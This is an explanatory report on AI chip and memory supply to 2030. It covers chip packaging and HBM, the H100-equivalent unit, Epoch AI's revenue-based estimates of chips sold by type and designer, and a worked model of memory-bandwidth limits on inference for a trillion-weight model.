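# Forecasting AI chip and memory supply to 2030: GPU numbers by type, memory bandwidth and the needs of frontier training

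## AI chips, their memory and how supply is measured

An AI chip is a data-centre processor built to do the vast number of parallel calculations that AI models require. Some are graphics processing units (GPUs), general-purpose parallel processors that Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD sell to cloud companies and other buyers. Others are custom accelerators that cloud companies design for their own data centres, such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI. Leaders of most major AI companies say they would buy more if they could.

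Forecasts of AI chip supply and demand to 2030 matter to anyone planning a data centre, a power station or an export rule. Nobody publishes a full count of the chips already sold, so analysts have to estimate that number before they can forecast future ones. They also have to forecast memory supply, because an AI chip is useless without fast memory attached, and memory has lately been harder to get than the processors.

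### Inside the package

The industry uses "chip" to mean a package of several pieces of silicon. Nvidia's B300, also known as Blackwell Ultra, made up most of the computing capacity Nvidia was selling by January 2026. At its centre are two logic dies, which do the computing. According to Nvidia, they hold 208 billion transistors in total and exchange data at 10 terabytes (TB) per second. Software treats the pair as a single processor. Nvidia uses two dies because a lithography machine can print only a limited area in one exposure, and each die is already close to that limit.

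Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the logic dies. Each stack is made of dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025), a teardown of the B300's predecessor, found eight stacks from the Korean manufacturer SK Hynix. The B200 holds up to 192 gigabytes (GB) in 64 DRAM dies, which Semiconductor Digest worked out to be 3 GB per die and eight dies per stack. Nvidia moved to taller stacks of 12 dies for the B300, according to Zuhair's *NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra AI GPUs To Be Called B300*, which cites the market research firm TrendForce. Eight stacks of 12 dies at 3 GB each give the B300 288 GB, of which *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a hardware guide from the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists 268 GB as usable.

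Logic dies and memory stacks sit side by side on a thin silicon wiring layer called an interposer, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough short connections between them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC calls its version of this packaging CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. Blackwell chips use a variant, CoWoS-L, in which small silicon bridges make the dense connections between neighbouring dies and stacks.

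### Who makes the parts

Nvidia designs the B300 but manufactures none of the silicon in it. TSMC makes the logic dies, as it does for nearly every leading AI chip. It prints many dies on a wafer, a disc of silicon typically 300 mm across (IAPS, *How AI Chips Are Made*), and then cuts them apart. Some dies are defective. The share that work is called the yield, and a factory with a lower yield needs more wafers to make the same number of chips.

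SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all HBM. They ship finished stacks to TSMC, which joins them to the logic dies. By the end of 2025, HBM had reached about two-thirds of the component cost of chips from the four leading US designers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Component cost includes logic, memory, packaging and small items such as the board, but not networking, cooling or buildings. The three memory companies also make memory for phones, cars and games consoles, and AI demand raised prices in those markets too during 2025.

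ASML, a Dutch company further up the supply chain, is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. TSMC needs them to make its most advanced logic chips, and the memory companies need them for newer DRAM. China's Huawei is the main exception to this arrangement. US export controls cut it off from TSMC, and it builds its Ascend chips through a separate manufacturing chain.

### Speed, capacity and bandwidth

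A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication or an addition. Analysts measure the size of a computing job in FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A petaFLOP/s is 10^15 operations per second.

Speed depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the speed but reduces precision. The B300 gains more speed than this, since Nvidia rates it at 15 petaFLOP/s with 4-bit numbers and its 8-bit speed is about 5. A speed quoted without its number format can therefore mislead by a factor of three.

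Memory also needs two figures, capacity and bandwidth. Capacity is how much data the chip can hold, and bandwidth is how much data the memory can deliver to the processor each second. The B300 holds 288 GB and delivers 8 TB per second, so its processor needs 36 milliseconds to read the whole memory once. Capacity determines whether a model fits on a given number of chips, and bandwidth determines how fast the chips can work through it. A new product can improve one without the other. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) lists two generations of Nvidia rack, each with 72 GPUs. The newer GB300 rack holds 20.7 TB, compared with the GB200's 13.4 TB, but both deliver 576 TB per second.

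To see which figure limits a task, the same article uses a simple approximation:

time ≈ the larger of (operations ÷ FLOP/s) and (bytes moved ÷ bandwidth)

The processor can calculate and fetch data at the same time, so the slower activity sets the pace.

Whether arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth limits an AI chip depends on the work it is doing. Training sets a model's weights, its internal numbers, by running enormous quantities of data through it. Chips process much of that data in parallel, so each weight they fetch is used in many calculations, and arithmetic speed tends to be the limit. Inference, which is running the finished model to produce output, has two stages. The chip first reads the user's input in parallel, so speed again depends mostly on arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and must fetch the weights again for every token.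 Epoch AI gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion weights. At 4 bits each, the weights fill 500 GB, so even a full rack at its rated bandwidth takes about 0.9 milliseconds per step to read them. Serving many users together spreads that time across them, but bandwidth still limited writing speed in the cases Epoch AI worked through.

Training and inference overlap. Developers now follow pretraining, the first phase of training, with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the scores. Generating those attempts is inference, and it puts the same load on memory as other inference.

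### Counting unlike chips

Adding up chips of different power is like adding up lorries and vans. The common remedy is the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after the Nvidia GPU that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, defines it by peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit speed of an H100)

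Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e.

A count of chips and a count of H100e can therefore grow at quite different rates. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of Google TPUs rose about 65%, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. These figures imply that Broadcom shipped about 485,000 TPUs in the second quarter, and that the average computing power per chip rose from 2.1 to 2.5 H100e. Someone forecasting packaging or assembly needs the number of chips, while someone forecasting computing power needs the H100e total.

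The choice of 8-bit arithmetic is also a convention, and it sometimes changes estimates substantially. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that without chip exports or smuggling to China, the United States would have a 21- to 49-fold advantage over China in AI computing power produced in 2026. The figure depends on whether one counts the 8-bit or the 4-bit speed of Blackwell chips.

A more serious weakness is that H100e measures peak speed and ignores memory. Nvidia's H200 has 141 GB of memory and 4.8 TB per second of bandwidth, against 80 GB and 3.35 TB per second for the H100, yet Epoch AI's sales table counts each as one H100e. The H200 is the better chip for generating long answers. Epoch AI itself calls the unit an imperfect proxy based on paper specifications, and real systems fall well short of those specifications. When its researchers fitted their inference model to 111 benchmark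 runs on Nvidia GPUs, they estimated that the GPUs reached about 65% of peak arithmetic speed and 30% of peak bandwidth, though the bandwidth figure also reflects time the GPUs spent communicating with one another.

In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) proposed an index for Epoch AI that takes memory and communication between chips into account. On agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks in many steps, a GB300 has roughly 25 times the inference capacity of an H100 but only 2.5 times its 8-bit speed, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). Some of that difference comes from wiring, because GPUs linked in groups of 72 have about 1.9 times the capacity of nearly identical ones linked in groups of eight. These figures are modelled for one kind of workload and would differ for another.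 Worldwide, agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in one year while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. H100e is therefore a fair way to add up arithmetic capacity but a poor measure of how much inference the world can do.

### Stock and additions

The installed stock is all the computing power in existence, and annual additions are the computing power that new chips contribute in one year. Factory capacity limits annual additions, while the installed stock is what AI developers have to share at any moment. Forecasts that confuse the two are badly wrong.

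Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power was above 15 million H100e at the start of 2026. The stock had tripled during 2025, so two-thirds of it was less than a year old. Additions in 2025 were 2.7 times those of 2024. In round numbers, if the stock grew from 5 million to 15 million H100e in 2025, additions were 10 million that year and about 3.7 million the year before.

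Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, down from a factor of roughly six in 2023. When growth in additions slows, growth in the stock falls only gradually towards the same rate. Continuing the round numbers, additions of 25 million H100e in 2026 would bring the stock to 40 million, 2.7 times its earlier level, and another year of 2.5-fold growth in additions would multiply the stock by just under 2.6.

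The "installed" figure is also larger than the computing power actually running, because Epoch AI counts chips that are delivered and ready to install, including some still waiting for a data centre, and does not subtract retired ones. Including retired chips matters little for now, since so much of the stock is new.

### How a forecast fits together, and who makes it

Forecasters link five kinds of estimate. The first is sales, where they divide a designer's revenue by its average price, type by type, to get the number of chips already delivered. To estimate how many chips developers will need, they divide the workload of future models, in FLOP and in bytes, by what one chip can do at a realistic utilisation (the share of peak speed it achieves in practice). They check that number against spending, because buyers cannot order more than they can pay for. They then convert chips into components,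 so that a million B300s become two million logic dies and eight million HBM stacks, and convert the components into wafers. The last estimate is factory capacity, measured in wafers per month. A package missing one memory stack cannot ship, so the scarcest component limits how many packages can be shipped. Errors compound when estimates are multiplied, so three factors that are each 20% too high give a result 73% too high.

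Forecasters have different incentives. Research groups such as Epoch AI publish their data for free and want a reputation for accuracy. Epoch AI describes its aim as understanding AI's effects on society rather than financial analysis, but it also sells custom research and advice, and a group devoted to AI's growth has some interest in that growth being important. Market analysts such as TrendForce and SemiAnalysis sell their numbers. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* recommend the company's Accelerator Model, which has quarter-by-quarter shipment estimates. Customers who invest on bad estimates lose money and may not renew, which gives these firms a real incentive to be accurate. But a striking revision also brings publicity, and outsiders can seldom check a model that only subscribers see.

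Chip companies know the most about their own output, but they also have the most to gain from how others see it. In December 2025 a Micron executive vice president called the memory shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years in the industry. That may well be right, and other evidence of a shortage supports it, but a memory seller also benefits if customers believe it when they negotiate prices and long contracts. Listed companies face legal penalties for misleading investors, so their reported sales deserve more trust than their remarks about future demand.

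Scenario writers, such as the AI Futures Project, use chip numbers in a larger story about where AI is heading. They gain readers if the story is dramatic, but lose credibility if a dated prediction fails. Policy groups have a case to argue. IFP gave its estimate of the American lead while arguing that chip exports to China would erode it, though it published both ends of the range.

These forecasters also use one another's figures. Epoch AI bases its sales estimates partly on company statements, analysts' figures and press reports, and scenario writers draw on published estimates like these. Several forecasts may therefore agree only because they are based on the same guess about Nvidia's shipments.

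## Estimating how many AI chips of each type have been sold

Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but not the number of chips behind it, so outsiders who want a count have to start from the money. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the documentation for the group's sales database, gives enough detail for anyone to repeat the calculation:

chips of one type = hardware revenue × that type's share of revenue ÷ its average price

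Nvidia publishes the revenue. Epoch AI infers the shares from executives' remarks and the prices from press and analyst reports.

### Nvidia's revenue, divided by type and price

Nvidia splits its Data Center revenue into Compute and Networking. Compute has been 80–85% of the total in recent years. It includes GPUs and the servers Nvidia builds around them. Epoch AI subtracts 1–4% from Compute revenue for software and cloud rental. Compute revenue was $38.9 billion in fiscal 2024, $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025, and $111.0 billion in the first nine months of fiscal 2026. Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2025 is roughly calendar 2024.

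Since 2022 Nvidia has sold three generations of AI chip: Ampere (the A100), Hopper (the H100 and H200) and Blackwell (the B200 and B300). It has also sold slower versions for China, such as the H20. Nvidia doesn't regularly break down its sales by chip type, but executives told investors that Blackwell revenue was $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025 and nearly 70% of Data Center compute revenue in the next quarter. Epoch AI estimates H20 sales largely from China's share of Nvidia's revenue, which was about 13% in 2024. It groups similar models and treats sales of the L40, a less powerful data-centre GPU, as zero.

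Prices are harder to establish. Nvidia seems to have last published a list price for a flagship AI product in 2020, and large buyers negotiate discounts. Reports also confuse the price of a GPU with the price of a server. By one estimate, an eight-GPU H100 server sells for 38% more than its GPUs alone, but Nvidia receives only part of that premium because companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of the servers. Reported prices for an H100 without a server were about $20,000–25,000 by late 2024. Epoch AI uses $25,000–32,000 for that year, partly to account for servers and the more expensive H200.

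Most Blackwell GPUs are sold in racks of 72, so Epoch AI used rack prices to estimate the price per GPU. SemiAnalysis put a GB200 rack at $3.2–3.5 million, or $44,000–49,000 per GPU, while the bank HSBC put it at $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. Part of the rack price covers networking equipment, which Nvidia reports separately. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2024 that a B200 would cost $30,000–40,000. Epoch AI estimates $33,000–42,000 per GPU for the GB200, and calls the width of this range "somewhat unprincipled". It adds 10–20% for the GB300, mainly because of the extra memory.

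In fiscal 2025, for example, subtracting 3% from Compute revenue leaves $99.2 billion in hardware revenue. Blackwell accounts for $11 billion of this and the H20 for 13%, which leaves $75.3 billion for the H100 and H200. The price used for each chip type is the geometric mean of Epoch AI's range.

| Type | Revenue | Price used | Chips | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | $75.3bn | $28,200 | 2.67m | 1 | 2.67m |
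| H20 | $12.9bn | $12,200 | 1.06m | 0.15 | 0.16m |
| B200 | $11.0bn | $37,200 | 0.30m | 2.5 | 0.75m |
| Total | $99.2bn | | 4.03m | | 3.58m |

Epoch AI's own estimates for calendar 2024 are 2.67 million H100s and H200s, 0.96 million H20s and 0.20 million B200s. The B200 estimate is lower than the fiscal-year figure mainly because the fiscal year includes January 2025, when Blackwell sales were rising fast. H20s made up about a quarter of the chips Nvidia sold that year but less than 5% of the computing power.

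The price range alone makes the H100 and H200 total uncertain by several hundred thousand chips. $75.3 billion corresponds to 2.35 million chips at $32,000 each, or 3.0 million at $25,000. Epoch AI accounts for this uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for every uncertain input and calculates the resulting number of chips. Its median estimate for the third quarter of 2024 was 791,000 H100s and H200s, with 90% of the results between 676,000 and 930,000.

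### Checking the model against Nvidia's disclosure

In late 2025, Huang said that outside China, Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs, for $100 billion, and 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October. The Blackwell figure counts each logic die as a GPU, as the slide noted in small print. Each Blackwell chip has two dies, so the figure is equivalent to 3 million chips in the usual sense.

Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper GPUs and 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs over the same period. It is about 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell.

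The close match on Hopper is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 its researchers found a bug that had set Nvidia's prices higher than intended. Fixing the bug pushed the estimate of H100s and H200s above what Nvidia had apparently sold, so they raised their price assumptions slightly and ended up with almost the same total as before. Blackwell is therefore the better test, because the Hopper estimate agrees with the disclosure partly as a result of Epoch AI adjusting it to agree.

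Huang's figure of $100 billion for Hopper revenue also doesn't quite match Epoch AI's split of Nvidia's revenue, which assigns about $126 billion to Hopper. At the price of $25,000 per GPU implied by Huang's figures, $126 billion would be about 5 million GPUs, too many to round to his 4 million. Huang may have rounded the revenue heavily, or some of the $126 billion may belong to servers, L40s or other generations.

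Rounding is unlikely to explain the Blackwell gap, since 2.5 million chips would be 5 million dies. Epoch AI may have credited Hopper with revenue that belongs to Blackwell, but that would explain only part of the gap. Moving roughly $8 billion from Hopper to Blackwell would bring Hopper down to 4 million GPUs but add only about 200,000 to Blackwell, for a total of 2.7 million.

A pricing error alone could explain the gap. At Epoch AI's prices, 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs cost roughly $100 billion. If Nvidia sold 3 million for that sum, the average price was about $33,000 rather than $39,000. That is plausible if many buyers chose standalone B200s or the slower B100, since both cost less than the rack versions whose prices Epoch AI uses. Epoch AI's researchers left the question open. A 15% error is tolerable for forecasting, because sales have recently grown by that much about every two months.

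### Designers that do not publish chip revenue

AMD's case is the most similar to Nvidia's. AMD reports combined revenue for its Instinct AI GPUs and server processors, but has said that Instinct revenue passed $5 billion in 2024. Epoch AI estimates the split for each quarter, then divides Instinct revenue by price as before. It estimates Instinct revenue for the third quarter of 2025 at between $1.7 billion and $2.4 billion, so the chip count would be uncertain even if prices were known exactly.

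Google has mostly kept its TPUs for its own data centres, so Epoch AI estimates their numbers from the revenue of Google's supplier, Broadcom, which turns Google's design into a finished chip and places the orders with TSMC. Broadcom earned about $20 billion in revenue from AI semiconductors in fiscal 2025 and said that custom accelerators made up around 65% of its AI semiconductor revenue, which gives $13 billion. Google probably accounted for about 90% of that, or $12 billion.

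No market price existed for TPUs in that period either, so Epoch AI estimates what one costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's gross margin)

A TPU v7 costs Broadcom an estimated $4,600–5,500. Broadcom's margin is about 60%, so Google pays roughly $12,000 per chip. The news site The Information reported the same price, although one semiconductor research firm put it at $8,000. The assumed margin strongly affects the estimated number of chips sold. A chip that costs $5,000 to make sells for $10,000 at a 50% margin and $14,300 at 65%, so the same revenue could mean about 40% more chips at the lower margin.

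Epoch AI must also estimate which TPU generations Google was buying, and it relies heavily on conversations with people who know the programme. In January 2026 it concluded that Google had moved to newer generations faster than it had assumed, and it also revised its margins. These changes raised its estimate of TPU computing power by 36% but its estimate of the number of chips by only 5%. A forecast based on the older H100e figures would therefore have been far too low, even though the chip count barely changed.

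Broadcom's revenue has since become harder to divide among its customers. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts that shipments of TPUs for Anthropic and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta were all increasing, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that in the same quarter Broadcom began production shipments of Google's new TPU 8i and started shipping OpenAI's first chip. Broadcom expected $21.7 billion of AI semiconductor revenue in the following quarter, more than in all of fiscal 2025. An error of ten percentage points in Google's share now changes the estimate by far more chips than it did a year ago.

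Epoch AI's estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips shows how far an indirect estimate can miss. Epoch AI started with two large data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic, where satellite images and company statements suggested there were about a million Trainium2 chips. It then had to guess what share of Anthropic's chips were at those sites and what share of all Trainium2 chips Anthropic used, and it published a figure of 2.5 million. In February 2026 Amazon announced that it had "1.4 million chips landed", and Epoch AI cut its estimate to match. A version of the data-centre model that Epoch AI still publishes gives 1.9 million, with a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million, so Amazon's figure is within the range but near the bottom.

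For 2024, estimates of the number of older Amazon chips range from about 200,000 to a million, but these chips are so weak that even a million would provide only about 20% of the total computing power of Amazon-designed chips. Epoch AI leaves out the newer Trainium3 for lack of evidence, so its Amazon total may be too low.

Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei and chooses among other analysts' counts, which differ widely. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of the Ascend 910B and 653,000 of the more powerful 910C, while the broker Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department put all Ascend production at 200,000, possibly because it counted only chips made entirely in China. Epoch AI settled on 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs, mostly following SemiAnalysis because its work was the most detailed. Converting the chips to H100e adds more uncertainty because published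 speeds for the 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, is an exception because its annual report gives unit sales, which makes its sales the best documented in the database. It sold 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,200 low-priced chips for small devices, a number it infers from their revenue, and estimates that Cambricon sold 110,000 Siyuan 590s. Each has about a quarter of an H100's speed, so together they add less than 30,000 H100e.

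Epoch AI does not count chips designed by Meta, Microsoft, Intel or start-ups such as Cerebras. It thinks these chips together provide less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

### Sales to date by type

The table below adds up the quarterly estimates that Epoch AI published in January 2026, with its later correction for Amazon and its figures for Cambricon. The estimates cover 2022 to about October 2025 for Nvidia and Google, 2024 to September 2025 for AMD, and 2024 to December 2025 for the rest. The price ranges cover all models and years.

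| Designer and type | Estimated price | Chips sold | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100, A800 | $10,000–15,000 | 1.0m | 0.3m |
| Nvidia H100, H200 | $22,000–35,000 | 4.3m | 4.3m |
| Nvidia H800, H20 (for China) | $10,000–35,000 | 1.6m | 0.3m |
| Nvidia B200 | $33,000–42,000 | 1.6m | 4.0m |
| Nvidia B300 | $38,000–49,000 | 0.9m | 2.4m |
| Google TPU, all types | $1,700–14,700 | 5.7m | 3.1m |
| Amazon Trainium2 | about $4,000 | 1.4m | 0.9m |
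| Amazon, older types | no estimate | 0.2–1.0m | under 0.2m |
| AMD Instinct, all types | $6,000–30,000 | 0.8m | 1.0m |
| Huawei Ascend 910B, 910C | $15,000–20,000 | 1.25m | 0.7m |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | $6,400–8,500 | 0.14m | 0.04m |

The total is 19 to 20 million chips, which together have the computing power of about 17 million H100s. Nvidia sold roughly half the chips but about two-thirds of the computing power. Google's 5.7 million TPUs outnumber Nvidia's H100s and H200s but have less total computing power, because most were small, cheap chips. The 1.5 million H20s that Nvidia sold to China have only as much computing power as 90,000 B200s.

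Epoch AI now puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Nvidia's sales in November and December account for most of the difference between this estimate and the table's total. Epoch AI's later analysis of performance per dollar estimates that buyers spent $15.5 billion on the GB200 and $32.0 billion on the GB300 in the fourth quarter. At Epoch AI's usual prices, that is about 1.2 million GPUs, or 2.9 million H100e, of which the table already includes 0.7 million for October. The database's first release gave a total of more than 15 million H100e, based on less complete data.

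Public figures for 2026 are patchier. The most detailed comes from *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (2026), by Venkat Somala and Josh You of Epoch AI, which puts Broadcom's third-quarter shipments at about 800,000 TPUs, or 2 million H100e. A year earlier, Google had received about 780,000 TPUs, equal to 0.8 million H100e. Total computing power therefore grew two and a half times, though the number of chips hardly changed. Nvidia had started shipping its next generation, Rubin, by autumn 2026 but had recognised no revenue from it by the end of its July quarter, according to Epoch AI. Estimates based on revenue leave out a new chip until its sales are recognised.

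### Why the published growth rates differ

Epoch AI has published two growth rates for AI computing power. The older estimate is that total available capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Josh You and Isabel Juniewicz, 2026) reports that the capacity added each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Both rates describe additions to the stock of chips, since Epoch AI obtained the 3.3 (90% range 2.7 to 4.1) by fitting a trend to quarterly sales, not to the running total. They differ mainly because the older rate includes the surge of 2023, when Nvidia's H100 went on sale in large numbers.

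The stock has still grown faster than additions since then, for a reason that is easy to see in the arithmetic:

growth of the stock over a year = 1 + (additions in the year ÷ stock at the start)

If yearly additions keep growing 2.5 times a year, the stock eventually grows at the same rate, and each year's additions settle at 1.5 times the stock at the start of that year. After a surge like the one in 2023, additions are large compared with the small stock companies had bought before, so the stock grows faster than additions for a while.

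Epoch AI's quarterly data put the stock of AI chips at 0.3 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2022, 1.6 million at the end of 2023, 6.7 million at the end of 2024 and about 20 million at the end of 2025. The stock grew by a factor of 5.6 in 2023, 4.3 in 2024 and 3.0 in 2025. The 2024 figure is inflated because the data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only that year. The stock of Nvidia and Google chips alone grew 3.6 times in 2024 and about 3.3 times a year over 2024 and 2025, which matches the older published rate only by coincidence.

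Epoch AI's figure for one-year growth in computing capacity, published in November 2026, was lower again, at 2.6 times. Projecting the stock forward at 3.3 times a year therefore assumes something like a repeat of 2023's growth. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, for Nvidia chips only, put growth in capacity since 2019 at 2.3 times a year, which also suggests 2023 was unusual.

Additions have grown because of both higher spending and better chips. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $120 billion spent on AI chips in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant dollars. Spending thus grew by a factor of 1.6, and the remaining factor of about 1.5 came from getting more 8-bit computing power per dollar. Performance per dollar barely changed from the start of 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Blackwell chips came to dominate sales. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in additions has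 slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may also reflect a lull between chip generations.

### From sale to operation

A chip that Nvidia has sold may still be in a server maker's factory or in a warehouse waiting for power. Epoch AI aims to count chips on delivery, but the stage its data captures varies by company. It counts Nvidia's chips when Nvidia books the revenue. Its TPU estimates measure what Broadcom has produced. Amazon describes its chips as "landed", which could mean either delivered or running.

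Epoch AI does not estimate how long installation takes, but one to two quarters is a reasonable allowance. This delay matters because the stock is growing quickly. If the stock triples every year, chips sold at least three months ago make up 76% of all chips sold to date, and those sold at least six months ago make up 58%. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 15 million would have been running with a lag of one quarter, and between 11 and 12 million with a lag of two. Slower growth raises these shares, to 79% and 62% if the stock multiplies by 2.6 every year.

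Trainium2 should offer a way to measure the lag, since Epoch AI has estimated both deliveries and operating chips. Its delivery timeline gives about 300,000 chips in 2024 and 450,000 in the first half of 2025, a total of 750,000. Its satellite-based estimate of the chips online at Amazon's two big Anthropic sites in mid-2025 is also about 750,000. If both estimates were right, every Trainium2 that Amazon had received would have been running at those two sites. That is hard to believe, so probably either Amazon received its chips earlier than the timeline shows or fewer were running than estimated.

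## How much memory and bandwidth large models need

Memory bandwidth often limits how much text an AI chip can produce. Each step takes as long as the slower of its arithmetic and its data movement, so every machine has a break-even ratio of operations to bytes. A GB200 rack of 72 GPUs performs 720 petaFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic and moves 576 TB per second, or 1,250 operations for each byte moved. Bandwidth limits any task that needs fewer operations per byte than this, and arithmetic speed limits the rest.

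### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

Inference has two stages, prefill (reading the input) and decode (writing the answer). In prefill, the chip uses each weight thousands of times per fetch. In decode with a single user, it does one multiplication and one addition with each weight it fetches. A 4-bit weight is half a byte, so this is four operations per byte, a tiny fraction of what the rack could do.

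Batching, or serving many users together, closes part of the gap because the chip can apply each weight it fetches to every user's next token. Most large models now need very big batches for this to work because they are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised sub-networks. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of its trillion weights for any one token. Counting only the weights, a GB200 rack would need nearly 10,000 users in a batch to reach 1,250 operations per byte.

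Batching also doesn't reduce the amount of KV cache the chip must read per token, because each user has a separate cache. For every token, each layer of the model computes a key and a value, which are lists of numbers the model uses when processing later tokens. The chip stores them in the cache to avoid recomputing them at each step. A user's cache grows with every token, and the chip must read all of it to generate the next one.

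### A trillion-weight model on one rack

Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI published the fullest public calculation in May 2026. They modelled Kimi K2.6 on GB200 racks, with 4-bit weights and an 8-bit cache, and mostly considered requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. These requests are slightly longer than the average on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Coding agents average about 25,000 tokens of input, and long sessions reach hundreds of thousands.

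Prefill comes first. Each active weight needs two operations per token, so 8,000 tokens need 512 trillion operations, which take the rack 0.71 milliseconds (ms). The model must also compare each token with those before it, a process called attention:

attention operations per token = 2 × (key size + value size) × earlier tokens × heads × layers

Kimi K2.6 has 61 layers with 64 attention heads each, according to Nvidia (2026). Each key and value has 128 numbers, and the average input token has 4,000 others before it. Attention therefore adds 8 billion operations per token. The rack does these operations in 8-bit arithmetic, at half its 4-bit speed. They take another 0.18 ms per user, bringing the total to 0.89 ms, which Epoch AI rounds to 1 ms.

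Data movement in prefill takes far less time than arithmetic. The rack reads 500 GB of weights once for the whole batch, which takes 0.87 ms, and writes each user's cache in less than 0.001 ms. With 100 users, arithmetic takes 89 ms and data movement takes about 0.9 ms.

Decode, by contrast, is limited by memory bandwidth. To write 1,000 tokens, the rack reads the weights 1,000 times, which takes 868 ms however many users share the batch. It also reads each user's cache. Kimi K2.6 stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, or 35 kilobytes per token across all 61 layers. The average cache during decode covers 8,500 tokens and fills 299 MB, and reading it 1,000 times takes 0.52 ms. The arithmetic for one user's answer takes 0.28 ms. Each added user therefore adds more reading time than arithmetic time, so arithmetic never becomes the limit in decode alone.

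A rack that ran the two stages in turn would waste bandwidth in prefill and arithmetic in decode. Operators avoid this with chunked prefill, in which the rack works on the next users' input while it writes answers for the current ones. The total time for a batch of B users is then the larger of two sums. With Epoch AI's rounded figures, in milliseconds, they are:

arithmetic = 1.0 × B + 0.5 × B
data movement = 869 + 0.5 × B

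The sums are equal at B = 869. Below that number, each extra user adds output but takes little extra time, because the rack has to read the weights anyway. Above it, total output stops rising and each user waits longer. At the limit, the rack writes 1,000 tokens per user every 1.5 ms, or 667,000 tokens per second.

Epoch AI gives the time for decode arithmetic as 0.3 ms per user in one place and 0.5 ms in another, and its formula matches the lower figure. With 0.3 ms, the break-even batch becomes about 1,090 users, or about 1,340 without any rounding. The table shows the unrounded results for three input lengths.

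| Time for a 1,000-token answer | 8,000 tokens in | 25,000 tokens in | 128,000 tokens in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill arithmetic, per user | 0.89 ms | 3.96 ms | 56.9 ms |
| Decode arithmetic, per user | 0.28 ms | 0.66 ms | 2.9 ms |
| Cache reading, per user | 0.52 ms | 1.56 ms | 7.8 ms |
| Weight reading, shared by the batch | 868 ms | 868 ms | 868 ms |
| Break-even batch | 1,340 users | 280 users | 17 users |

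Epoch AI's break-even batch for 25,000 tokens is 130 users, about half the figure in the table. Part of the difference could come from how attention is counted. If the rack compared every input token with the whole input, rather than only with the tokens before it, the break-even batch would be about 180. Either way, the break-even batch falls steeply as the input gets longer, because attention arithmetic in prefill grows with the square of the input length while cache reading grows only in proportion to it.

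### Correcting for real performance

Emberson and Sevilla corrected their model using 111 benchmark runs from InferenceX, a public collection run by SemiAnalysis. The runs used Kimi K2.5, which has the same architecture as K2.6. The researchers adjusted three parameters until the predicted time to the first token and the time between later tokens best matched the measurements. The best fit had an efficiency of 65% for arithmetic and 30% for bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 ms per step. The correction lowered a GB200 rack's estimated output from a little over 600,000 tokens per second to 400,000.

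That figure is an extrapolation. The uncorrected model overestimated the benchmark results fivefold on average, though by less at high output. Even the largest Kimi runs used much less hardware than a full rack.

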